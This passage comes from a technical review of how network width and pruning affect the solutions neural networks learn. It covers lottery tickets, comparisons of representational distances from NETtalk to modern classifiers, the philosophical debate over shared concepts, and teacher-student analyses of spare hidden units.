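The multiplexor figures come from 100 runs of each kind. Learning with eight units and then cutting down to four took a median of 45 passes, compared with 52 for learning with four.

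The random mapping figures are averages over ten sets of patterns, with 100 runs of each kind per set. On one set, 55% of runs with trimming failed, compared with 38% of runs with networks that were small from the start. On the other nine sets, trimming reduced the average failure rate from 14.7% to 3.1%.

The starting size therefore affects whether training finds a solution at the final size. But Mozer and Smolensky compared only success rates and training times, not the hidden units of the successful networks. For instance, a multiplexor network could give each data input its own hidden unit, and the results don't show whether trimmed networks did this more often than the others.

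A further experiment suggests that trimming doesn't always lead to a single answer. The researchers removed input units instead of hidden units from a network that used seven features to tell eastbound from westbound trains. The task needed at least two features, and either of two pairs was enough. All 100 runs ended with one of these pairs, whereas removing inputs at random would do so only 9.5% of the time.

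Mozer and Smolensky were also surprised that networks often stayed above the required performance level after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. They took this as a sign that the networks hadn't spread their solutions over all the units. That doesn't quite follow, because a network that spreads its solution evenly can also tolerate the loss of one unit, as Bullinaria's large networks did.

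### Why units that the solution doesn't need can help training

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained networks with two and ten hidden units on exclusive-or, the simplest case for studying how spare units help. They then cut the ten-unit networks to two units, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained the networks again.

| Network | Runs that separated the classes correctly | Runs that reached zero error |
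|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden units from the start | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 10 hidden units | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| 10 cut to 2, reset and retrained | 91.5% | 79.4% |

The networks in the top and bottom rows had the same number of hidden units during the final training run but different starting weights, which were random in one case and selected in the other. The starting weights therefore explain most of the difference in success.

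Frankle and Carbin compared this to a lottery. A pair of hidden units may start with weights from which back-propagation can solve the task, and a wider layer contains more pairs. Ten units contain five separate pairs. If each pair had the success rates of a two-unit network and the pairs didn't affect one another, at least one pair would separate the classes in 97% of runs and reach zero error in 62%. The ten-unit networks unsurprisingly did better than this, since ten units also contain 40 other pairs and all the units train together. On this account, spare units give training more chances to find a solution, and most of them aren't needed once it has.

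For larger networks, Frankle and Carbin removed individual weights instead of whole units. They called the surviving connections, with their original starting values, a winning ticket if the smaller network could match the full one. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation error 2.51 times as fast as the same connections with new random weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. They conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a subset of the weights that has good starting values, but said this was untested.

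A faster start doesn't show which solution a network reaches. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) found that retrained tickets repeatedly ended near the pruned network they came from, in the same region of low error, and computed very similar functions. Networks with the same connections but new random weights did not. In the networks studied, training at the small size usually leads to a different solution unless the starting weights carry over from the large network.

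However, the same starting weights can lead to different winning tickets. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) trained and pruned a network several times from identical starting weights, and found winning tickets that overlapped no more than expected by chance and weren't relabelled versions of one another. The rest of the training run therefore helps determine which small network a large one yields.

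### Many units, few dimensions

Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, objected to removing units because a trimmed network has few to spare, which makes it sensitive to noise and damage. He agreed that starting small was a poor alternative, because the designer rarely knows the critical number of units and small networks are more likely to get stuck. He proposed keeping every hidden unit but making the units vary together, so that a wide layer would act like a narrow one.

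Consider the table of incoming weights W, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. Its rank, R, is the number of independent directions among the rows. Any such table can be written as

W = UV,

where V has R rows. The layer then behaves as if the inputs first passed through R linear units, whose values are the only information about the input that reaches the N hidden units. Kruschke spoke of a bottleneck when R is smaller than the number of inputs. The bottleneck is local if N equals R, and distributed if N is larger than R.

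To create a distributed bottleneck, his method compares the total inputs of each pair of hidden units, i and j, over all training patterns p:

dᵢⱼ = Σₚ netᵢₚ netⱼₚ.

This number is positive if the two units tend to respond alike and negative if they tend to respond in opposite ways. The method adds three terms to the usual weight changes. The first makes similar units more similar and opposite units more opposite, the second keeps the average incoming weight vector at zero, and the third stops the weights from growing without limit. If the error stops falling, the method can weaken or reverse the first term, which lets the units separate again. Kruschke reported no simulations in this paper, so it gives a reason to expect compact solutions in wide layers but no evidence of which solutions would result.

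Smieja's distinction between N and R is useful even without his method. In his exclusive-or solution, one hidden unit detects "at least one input on" and the other detects "both on". The two units can have the same incoming weights, (1, 1), and differ only in their biases. The layer then has two units (N = 2) but only one direction, x₁ + x₂ (R = 1). Both units are still needed, because R limits which differences between inputs the layer can detect, while N limits how complicated its response to them can be.

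In Smieja's other solution, one unit detects 10 and the other detects 01, so the incoming weights can be (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This layer also has two units and one direction, but the direction is x₁ − x₂. Networks with the same N and R can therefore have different solutions.

The number of dimensions also depends on whether an analyst counts them in the incoming weights or in the hidden activations. If the units in the x₁ + x₂ solution switch fully on or off, the hidden activations are (0, 0) for input 00, (1, 0) for 01 and 10, and (1, 1) for 11. These three points don't lie on a line, so principal components analysis finds two dimensions in the activations, although the incoming weights have only one.

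A trained network can have far more hidden units than its function requires. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 512 units, to reproduce a smooth function of two inputs. It then used a mathematical construction to compress every layer without further training. The smallest tested width that kept the squared error within 5% of the original had a median of 28 units per layer, which left 304 times fewer weights and biases. The next width tested below 28 was 21, so the smallest sufficient width could be lower than 28. Training a network of width 28 from random weights might not lead to the same solution.

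### What pruned networks keep

Most recent work removes individual weights (pruning) and leaves the number of units unchanged. It is therefore a more direct test of whether structure from the large network survives than of the effect of width.

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) compared both kinds of small network on a task where the hidden weights are readable. The output should be on when all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. A hidden unit can supply evidence for a group through four positive weights, or against it through one positive and three negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit called each such pattern a code and counted how many of the large network's codes reappeared at the same unit.

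| Hidden layer | Incoming weights | Accuracy | Codes | Large network's codes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units from the start | 256 | 70.7% | 46 | Not comparable |
| 32 units, random half of weights removed before training | 256 | 73.6% | 98 | 20% |
| 32 units, half removed after training, rest reset and retrained | 256 | 76.7% | 107 | 53% |
| 32 units, half removed after training, rest kept and retrained | 256 | 79.0% | 119 | 61% |
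| 32 units, all weights | 512 | 77.1% | 106 | Reference |

These results are averages over five seeds and three ways of mixing the inputs. The pruned networks kept much more of the large network's structure than the randomly thinned ones, although the accuracies differed by only a few points. Even so, almost half the codes didn't return to their old units after a reset. Many of them reappeared at other units, so matching unit by unit underestimates how much the networks have in common. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that these are toy networks, whose codes are known in advance.

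Trimming can also preserve structure that the small network doesn't need. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on two families of parity problems, then removed the hidden units that mattered least to one combined problem. They ranked units by how much the error changed when each was removed, which is essentially Mozer and Smolensky's relevance. Brief retraining restored performance on the chosen problem. It was too short to learn the problem from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. Many trimmed networks could also still partly solve the other family, an ability that a small network trained only on the chosen problem would lack. How well they solved it varied greatly with the seed.

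Later work also supports the advantage in success rates. Michaud and colleagues trained a network with 1,200 units per layer on handwritten digits, then removed units. At 97% accuracy, the pruned network was smaller than any they could get by training small networks from scratch or by training them to imitate the large network's outputs. Both alternatives failed below about 25 hidden units.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied pruning in image classifiers called vision transformers. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a small circuit that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. These circuits contained 15.0% of the components in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in models that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights, so removing weights hadn't simplified the computation. Retraining alone caused part of the small increase, since an unpruned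 model given the same retraining also had slightly larger circuits.

Zhang contrasts this with language models that Gao and colleagues trained with most weights fixed at zero. The circuits in these models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to show whether the hypothesis is right. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would be a fairer test.

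Evidence from pruned language models is harder to interpret. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. After they removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 52% or 67% of its features, depending on the pruning method, had a close match in the pruned model. But two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features.

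Borobia and colleagues treat that 4% as a baseline, and their results far exceed it. However, they used seed 0 as the reference for comparing the original and pruned models. If both autoencoders started from the same weights, much of the agreement could come from that shared start. This might also help explain their most surprising result, that rarely active features survived best. Such features receive fewer weight changes, so they may stay closer to their starting weights.

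Pruning can also change a network internally before its accuracy falls. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, described image classifiers by the combinations of image patches that affect their answers. Pruning first removed combinations of four or more patches, whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Accuracy dropped noticeably only when simpler combinations began to disappear. In language models, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that pruning could disable a circuit or reverse its effect without standard tests detecting the damage.

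*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) progressively pruned a network and found that its representational geometry stayed similar to the original's for longer than its position in weight space did. Accuracy along the straight path between the original and pruned weights began to dip while the geometry was still largely intact. This dip shows that mixtures of the two sets of weights work badly, but the two networks may still compute the same function.

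Starting size may matter less when the number of units can change throughout training. *FlowGenesis* (2026) describes such a method and tests it on two image datasets and one dataset of news articles. Networks that started at very different sizes ended at similar sizes. Networks with different starting sizes differed in their hidden representations and predictions about as much as networks with the same starting size but different random seeds.

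## Networks of different sizes with similar internal distances

The hidden layers of separately trained networks might be similar as a whole even when no weights or single units match. The original NETtalk gave early evidence of this. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a version with 80 hidden units and 18,629 adjustable weights and biases until it got 95% of the sounds right in 1,000 common words. They then examined the hidden layer's response to each of the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences (such as c pronounced as k) in the training words.

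For each correspondence, they averaged each hidden unit's activation over all occurrences of that correspondence, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then used hierarchical clustering to build a tree from the distances between the points. This method starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, so correspondences that join early have similar hidden activations.

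The tree completely separated vowels from consonants. The letter was the next most important factor within the vowels, and the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and nobody could find units with the same function in different networks. But the three trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details.

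All three networks had 80 hidden units, so this tested the effect of the seed, not of width. It also relied on comparing trees by eye, which does not measure how closely they agree.

### How much of the grouping was in the data

The networks also shared their training data, and Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, found that much of the grouping was already in that data. He used a version of NETtalk with a separate output unit for each phoneme, so the targets contained no information about which sounds are alike. The hidden layer still arranged the vowels by place of articulation (whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth) and by tongue height.

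Rosenberg summarised the hidden responses to ten vowels with three factors, which are weighted mixtures much like principal components. He fitted these factors to textbook values for place and height, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. He also counted, without using the network, how often the dictionary spells each vowel with each letter. Four factors from this spelling table predicted place with a correlation of 0.95 and height with a correlation of 0.79. For instance, the vowels in "boot" and "book" are both back vowels, and the dictionary spells both with o or u about equally often.

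The result for height is weak because, with four factors and ten vowels, random numbers would typically give a correlation of about 0.67. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height might require several letters at once. For place of articulation, though, one could have predicted the arrangement from the spelling table without training a network.

How the experimenter encodes the task also matters. In Rosenberg's version, the consonants grouped mainly by letter, so the sounds that t helps spell in "test", "thin" and "this" were close together. In the version with three seeds, the consonants grouped more by sound. The outputs in that version were combinations of articulatory features, so similar consonants had similar targets. This probably explains part of the difference, but Rosenberg also averaged the activations by phoneme and measured similarity differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate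 the effect of the output code.

### Comparing two tables of distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, measured the similarity of two networks with a single number instead of comparing trees. For each network, they calculated the distance between the hidden responses to every pair of inputs, then correlated the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of hidden units because m inputs always give m(m − 1)/2 distances.

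Suppose three networks respond to items A, B and C as follows:

| Network | Response to A | Response to B | Response to C | Distances AB, AC, BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two hidden units) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 2 (three hidden units) | 0.90, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.98 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| 3 (two hidden units) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 |

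Every distance in network 2 is twice the corresponding distance in network 1, so the correlation between their distances is 1, even though their activations have nothing obvious in common. Network 3 has the same number of hidden units as network 1, but in network 3 A is closer to C than to B. The correlation between the distances in networks 1 and 3 is 0.5.

Like Smieja's similarity score, the measure stays the same when the points are shifted, rotated or reflected. It also stays the same when all the distances are scaled equally, as in the example, or when a constant is added to all of them. Distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 between three items would therefore correlate perfectly with the distances in network 1, even though the items would be much more evenly spaced.

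In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) developed the comparison of such tables into a general method for neuroscience. They wanted to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models without first matching each unit in a model to a recorded cell or a small region of a brain scan.

### Colour networks with three to ten hidden units

Laakso and Cottrell's networks had to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with one output unit for each colour. The original data were measurements of each sample at 61 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres. In their first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and the researchers presented the samples in four different ways:

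| Encoding | What the network received |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 of the measurements, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same 12 measurements as eight-bit numbers, using 96 input units |
| Gaussian | Each measurement as a bump of activity spread over five units |
| Sequential | The sample's position in the list, so sample 345 became 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

They trained five networks on each encoding, with different starting weights, and used the weights that gave the lowest error on 104 samples kept out of training. Each network gave 196,251 distances to compare.

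Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8, but the distances between input patterns in these three encodings were already correlated at about 0.6 to nearly 1. The sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others, and networks trained on it correlated somewhat less with the rest.

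The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. It used only a real encoding, now with all 61 measurements, and a variation on the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The other results were as follows:

| Comparison | Mean correlation, real encoding | Mean correlation, sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units, from 3 to 10 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
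| Ten networks with 5 hidden units and different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layers and input patterns, for 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.232 | 0.333 |

Changing the width made no more difference than changing the seed. The first row is based on only one network of each size per encoding, but it covers 28 pairs, and the correlations vary little. The low correlations with the inputs show that the similarity between networks didn't come merely from copying the input distances.

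The failure of the smallest networks doesn't prove that three is the critical number. Two hidden units can separate any number of items in an encoder task, where training can place each item independently. But colour samples share input units, which limits where training can put them. Nobody calculated whether a two-unit solution exists.

In a fuller version of the study, published in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell ranked the pairs of samples from closest to furthest and compared the rankings. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, reports that this again gave high similarity at all widths except one and two hidden units. Comparing rankings is a looser test than correlation because it uses only the order of the distances, not their sizes.

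### How much agreement the task guarantees

Part of the high correlation of 0.93 follows from the task. Suppose two networks with three hidden units each put all the samples of a colour at one corner of the cube of possible activations, with the five corners picked at random for each network. About a fifth of all pairs of samples have the same colour, so their distance is zero in both networks. This alone gives a correlation of roughly 0.8, even if the two networks place entirely different colours next to each other. Much of the agreement in the first experiment could have come from these same-colour pairs.

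A result that Laakso and Cottrell mention only briefly makes the second experiment more informative. Networks trained on the real encoding had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the sequential encoding, which they thought was probably due to shorter training. If both groups had packed each colour tightly, the correlation should have been much higher, unless the distances between colours were very unequal. So at least one group probably had not packed its colours tightly, yet the correlations between networks within that group were still 0.93 or above. Those networks must have shared some structure beyond the five categories.

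The low figure also limits the researchers' conclusion that networks can represent the world in similar ways despite having different "sensory organs".

### Can two networks represent the same thing?

Laakso and Cottrell wanted to settle a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept's meaning depends on its position in a space of neural activations, so that concepts with similar meanings are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied in 1992 that positions in two people's spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Establishing that would require knowing when a dimension in one person's space means the same as a dimension in another's, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

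They thought the number of hidden units made this worse. As Shea summarises the argument, if every hidden unit stands for a property, adding a unit adds a property to everything the network represents. A concept made up of "wet" and "drinkable" isn't the same as one made up of "wet", "drinkable" and "H₂O", so networks of different sizes could never share a concept.

Laakso and Cottrell answered that the dimensions don't need to match, because it is the distances between points that matter, and networks with different numbers of units can have the same distances. Churchland adopted this answer in 1998. According to the passage Shea quotes, he held that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other meaningful points and on its causal connections to features of the environment.

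Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. They held that a theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state similar to death, but he isn't dead. Sentences made of words with similar meanings also needn't have similar meanings themselves, and similar beliefs and desires needn't lead to similar actions. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however similar the two are.

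Their general point was that similar things, unlike identical ones, are alike only in particular respects, which may not be the ones that matter. For example, two landscapes can look much alike even though only one has a dangerous tiger in it.

Shea defended Churchland's programme, partly by changing it. He agreed that similarity makes no sense without the possibility of identity, but pointed out that two networks could in principle have a correlation of exactly 1. He also proposed that clusters of hidden responses carry meaning, not individual units. If two networks of different sizes sort the same samples into the same clusters, an extra unit doesn't have to add a property.

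On this account, matching distances are enough to show that two networks trained on the same samples and outputs represent the same things, but networks can also represent the same things without matching distances. For example, two networks could form the same five colour clusters but arrange them differently, and they would get a low similarity score despite representing the same colours.

The argument about extra units fails for the reason Shea gives. In the earlier example of three networks, the second has one more hidden unit than the first but exactly the same pattern of distances. The argument about respects is harder to dismiss, because a small distance between hidden responses can greatly affect the output. In Bullinaria's reading network, "pint" and "tint" had similar hidden responses but different pronunciations. Two such networks could therefore have almost identical distances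 but pronounce "pint" differently.

Shea suggested weighting distances by how much they change the next layer's response, an idea close to Sanger's reason for including outgoing weights. He presented it as an untested proposal.

### The same distances from different features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues made a related criticism of comparisons between image-recognition networks and primate visual systems. They argued that these comparisons can mislead researchers about how the systems work, because the images have so many features. Two systems can have similar internal distances even though they respond to different features of the same images.

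For example, suppose three objects have sizes of 1, 2 and 4 and brightnesses of 10, 20 and 40. One network's hidden layer responds only to size, so the distances between its objects are 1, 3 and 2. Another's responds only to brightness, so its distances are 10, 30 and 20. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 because brightness happens to be ten times size in these objects. A fourth object with a size of 1 and a brightness of 40 would have the same position as the smallest object in the first network and the largest in the second.

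In Laakso and Cottrell's first experiment, networks trained on wavelengths and networks trained on list positions had fairly similar hidden distances on the 627 original samples, although they had learned different things. Laakso and Cottrell counted this similarity as a success. The networks trained on list positions (the sequential encoding) received no information about light. They learned which parts of a list were red or yellow, which worked because the list was ordered by colour. If someone measured a new red sample and gave it a number from the purple part of the list, a network trained on wavelengths should call it red and one trained on list positions should call it purple.

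This objection is weaker for networks that differ only in width, because they receive the same inputs. But those inputs can contain several features that predict the answer, and two networks may rely on them to different degrees. Testing the networks on samples in which those features no longer occur together would show whether they differ in this way, while adding any number of samples of the same kind would not.

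### Faces and colours

How well the result generalizes depends on the task. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Adelaide, Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method and applied it to a broader range of networks. A wide variety of networks trained to categorise colours developed consistent structures, which matched how people judge colours to be related. In relatively simple networks trained on faces, however, the relations between facial categories could vary between networks, and some seemed artificial rather than reflecting which faces look alike.

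A possible explanation is that colours shade into one another. Some samples are on the boundary between yellow and green, and a network that has to give them intermediate or uncertain answers will tend to put those two categories side by side. If the faces in each category are clearly distinct from the rest, the task doesn't require any pair of categories to be closer than another, so their distances could depend on the starting weights. Giving each category its own output unit doesn't favour any pair either, since all the targets are equally far apart.

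This would also explain why three seeds produced much the same tree in NETtalk, while Smieja found that wide networks trained on parity nearly always had distinct solutions. Similar spellings often have similar sounds, but the most similar inputs in parity always have opposite targets. Shea mentions another exception, a 2000 study by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on one task developed quite different arrangements of their hidden responses. The colour networks may therefore be an unusually favourable case.

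### Width and seed in image classifiers

In 2020, two studies extended these comparisons to much larger networks. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer, Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks reached similar accuracy, but the distances between their responses to different images varied more from network to network in the later layers. Most of this variation was in how individual images were arranged within each category. The average positions of the categories were much more consistent across networks, so a comparison based on averages, like the one used for NETtalk, would have missed much of the variation.

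Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith varied both width and depth, the number of layers, in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* They used centred kernel alignment, which compares how much the responses to each pair of inputs overlap. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the overlaps between inputs i and j in the two layers, after subtracting each layer's average response, the score is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

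The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Like the correlation between distances, it can compare layers with different numbers of units.

Networks that were large relative to the amount of training data developed a block of consecutive layers with almost the same responses. A single principal component dominated these responses, and the block was specific to each trained network. Layers outside the block were often similar across networks of different widths and depths. Wide networks and deep networks with the same overall accuracy tended to make errors on different categories.

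These results support a narrower claim than Laakso and Cottrell's. Networks of different sizes can share much of their internal geometry, but extra capacity can also produce layers that even a second network of the same size does not reproduce. Laakso and Cottrell's networks, with three to ten hidden units in a single layer, were too small to reveal this.

### When the function determines the distances

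The experiments don't explain why networks agree when they do. Braun, Grant and Saxe showed in their work on two-layer linear networks, discussed earlier, that two networks can compute the same function without having the same representations, and vice versa. They also derived the conditions under which a network's function would determine its representation.

In a linear network with input x, the hidden responses are h = Wx and the outputs are Ah, where W and A are the tables of incoming and outgoing weights. The function the network computes depends only on the product M = AW. Tripling every weight into a hidden unit and dividing every weight out of it by three leaves M unchanged.

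Suppose network 1 in the earlier example is linear, and we change its second hidden unit in this way. The distances AB, AC and BC change from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.90, 0.40 and 0.98. The two sets of distances have a correlation of only 0.13, although both versions of the network give the same output for every input. Conversely, two networks can have the same incoming weights, and so the same distances, but compute different functions because their outgoing weights differ.

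Small weights remove this freedom. If the squared incoming weights of a unit add up to 1 and so do its squared outgoing weights, the total is 2. After tripling and dividing, it is 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1. The total is smallest when the two sums are equal. For the network as a whole, the corresponding condition is WWᵀ = AᵀA, where ᵀ means swapping the rows and columns of a table. It follows that

(WᵀW)² = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)W = Wᵀ(AᵀA)W = MᵀM.

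The squared distance between the hidden responses to inputs x and y is (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y), and WᵀW is now the square root of MᵀM. The distances therefore depend only on the function and the inputs, not on the number of hidden units, provided there are enough units to compute the function.

Ordinary training can satisfy this condition without an explicit preference for small weights. In a linear network trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the difference WWᵀ − AᵀA stays constant, so it remains close to zero if all the weights start close to zero. Two such networks that learn the same function will have nearly the same hidden distances, whatever their seeds and widths. If the weights start large, any initial imbalance persists, and networks with different seeds can compute the same function with different hidden distances.

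Braun and colleagues found that requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights has a similar effect. Noise in the outgoing weights does more damage when the hidden responses are large, and noise in the incoming weights does more damage when the outgoing weights are large, so a robust network needs small hidden responses and small outgoing weights. Noise in the inputs passes through the whole product M, so the damage it does depends only on the function, and robustness to it doesn't constrain the hidden layer.

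None of this applies exactly to logistic or tanh units, whose responses don't triple when their incoming weights do, but Theiss and colleagues found that minimising the squared weights often fixes the geometry in nonlinear networks too. NETtalk started with small weights, between −0.3 and 0.3, which gives an average square of 0.03. The weights of a trained version had an average size of 0.8, so their average square was at least 0.64.

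Wide networks can also have similar internal distances for a different reason. Before training, each hidden unit in a linear layer measures the inputs along a random direction. With many units, the errors average out, and the hidden distances become nearly proportional to the input distances. The squared distances typically deviate from proportionality by about 45% with 10 units but only 4.5% with 1,000. If a wide network can learn its task by changing its weights only slightly, its hidden distances stay nearly proportional to the input distances. Two such networks will have very similar hidden distances, but the similarity comes from the inputs rather than from training.

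Comparing the hidden distances with the input distances helps to separate the two cases. The low correlations in Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks suggest learning.

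## Training a network to copy one whose hidden units are known

Comparing trained networks can show that they agree, but not whether their hidden units match the structure behind the task. To test this, some researchers choose the weights of a "teacher" network with M hidden units and train a "student" network with K hidden units to reproduce the teacher's output for each input. Because they know the teacher's hidden units exactly, they can see what the student does with its K − M extra units when K is larger than M.

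In the simplest version, without biases, the teacher and the student compute

f*(x) = Σₘ aₘ* σ(wₘ* · x) and f(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x).

Here w · x is the weighted sum of inputs to a hidden unit, a is the unit's outgoing weight, and starred symbols belong to the teacher. A student unit copies a teacher unit if the two have the same incoming weights, apart from differences such as flipped signs.

### What spare units can become

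Suppose a teacher with one input and one hidden unit computes 2σ(3x), and the student has two hidden units. If σ has no symmetries, the student can match the teacher exactly in three ways:

| Solution | Unit 1: incoming, outgoing | Unit 2: incoming, outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Both units share the work | 3, a | 3, 2 − a |
| Unit 2 is silent | 3, 2 | anything, 0 |
| Unit 1 is silent | anything, 0 | 3, 2 |

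Each row covers infinitely many networks, and the rows are connected. For example, when unit 2 is silent, its incoming weight can change from −1 to 3 without affecting the output. The outgoing weight can then move gradually from unit 1 to unit 2 until unit 1 is silent and its own incoming weight is free to change. The two units have then swapped roles, and the error has stayed at zero throughout.

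*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this happens in general. A student of the smallest possible width has M! separate exact solutions, one for each order of its units, and adding one spare unit per layer connects them all into a single continuous set. This set is small compared with the set of points where training can stall when there are few spare units, but much larger than it when there are many, which may be why spare units make training easier.

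Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, list every role a hidden unit can play in a student that matches its teacher exactly. Besides sharing and silence, a group of units can have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add to zero, such as 5 and −5, so their contributions cancel. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero can contribute a constant, which a bias in the next layer offsets. With rectified linear units and some other activation functions, a group can contribute a linear function of the inputs, which other groups correct.

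Near-cancellation can be deceptive. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training often leads two units towards the same incoming weights while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For example, with two inputs x and z, the pair

50σ(z + 0.01x) − 50σ(z − 0.01x)

is approximately xσ′(z), where σ′ is the slope of σ. The two units together multiply x by a factor that depends on z, which neither could do alone. An analyst who saw nearly equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights might wrongly dismiss both units as spare.

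### Spare units and noisy data

Exact solutions assume data without noise. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) added random noise to the teacher's outputs and measured the student's final error against the noise-free outputs. They used each training example only once, so the student couldn't memorise a fixed training set.

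They first set all outgoing weights to 1 and trained only the incoming weights. The activation function was erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. For small learning rates η and noise with standard deviation ν, the final error is approximately

(ν²η / 2π) × (K − M + M/√3).

When the teacher has two hidden units, the bracket is 1.15 for a student with two and 4.15 for a student with five, so three spare units make the error 3.6 times as large. The spare units behave as if they were copying teacher units whose weights are all zero. They carry no information about the teacher, but their weights keep fluctuating in response to the noise. They don't duplicate the teacher's actual units because two copies of a unit would double its contribution, and the outgoing weights here can't shrink to compensate.

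Training the outgoing weights as well changed the result, and the change depended on the activation function:

| Hidden units | Error as K grows, incoming weights trained | Error as K grows, both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped (erf) | Rises | Falls |
| Rectified linear | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Linear | Rises | Stays about the same |

In one example, a student with five hidden units and an S-shaped activation function learned from a teacher with two hidden units. Two student units copied the first teacher unit and three copied the second. The outgoing weights in each group added up to approximately the outgoing weight of the teacher unit they copied. The copies had slightly different errors, which averaged out when the network added their outputs together. For a teacher with a single unit, the final error is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of hidden units in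 the student, so doubling K halves the error.

Hidden units in rectified linear students specialised less in individual teacher units. Even with fixed outgoing weights, they all overlapped to some extent with teacher units, and Goldt and colleagues suggested that this lack of specialisation prevents the averaging.

Students with S-shaped units are also not guaranteed to find the averaging solution. Large students could spend a long time with too many units copying one teacher unit and too few copying another. In linear networks, the researchers found a better solution by training only the incoming weights, with every outgoing weight fixed at 1/K. Training both layers from that solution would have left it unchanged, but training them from small random weights would never have reached it.

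These results make it risky to generalize from the many theories that still fix the outgoing weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), for example, analyses very wide students with fixed outgoing weights and leaves trainable ones to future work.

According to *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), when there is too little data, each student unit is equally correlated with every teacher unit. Above a threshold amount of data, a solution appears in which student units align with particular teacher units. Another solution appears at the same threshold, where the student units differ from one another but don't align with the teacher units, and the student generalizes poorly.

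### Students with too few units

A student with fewer units than its teacher can't match it exactly. It could copy some teacher units and ignore the rest, or use each of its units to approximate a group of teacher units. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (*Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, 2023) analyzed this choice for networks of erf units. Their teacher's units all have outgoing weights of 1, and their incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

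They first solved the case of a single student unit. To approximate a group of ℓ teacher units, its incoming weights should point in the average direction of the group's, with length 1/√(2ℓ − 1), and its outgoing weight should be ℓ. The remaining average squared error is

L(ℓ) = (2/π) × (ℓ arcsin(1/2) − ℓ² arcsin(1/(2ℓ))).

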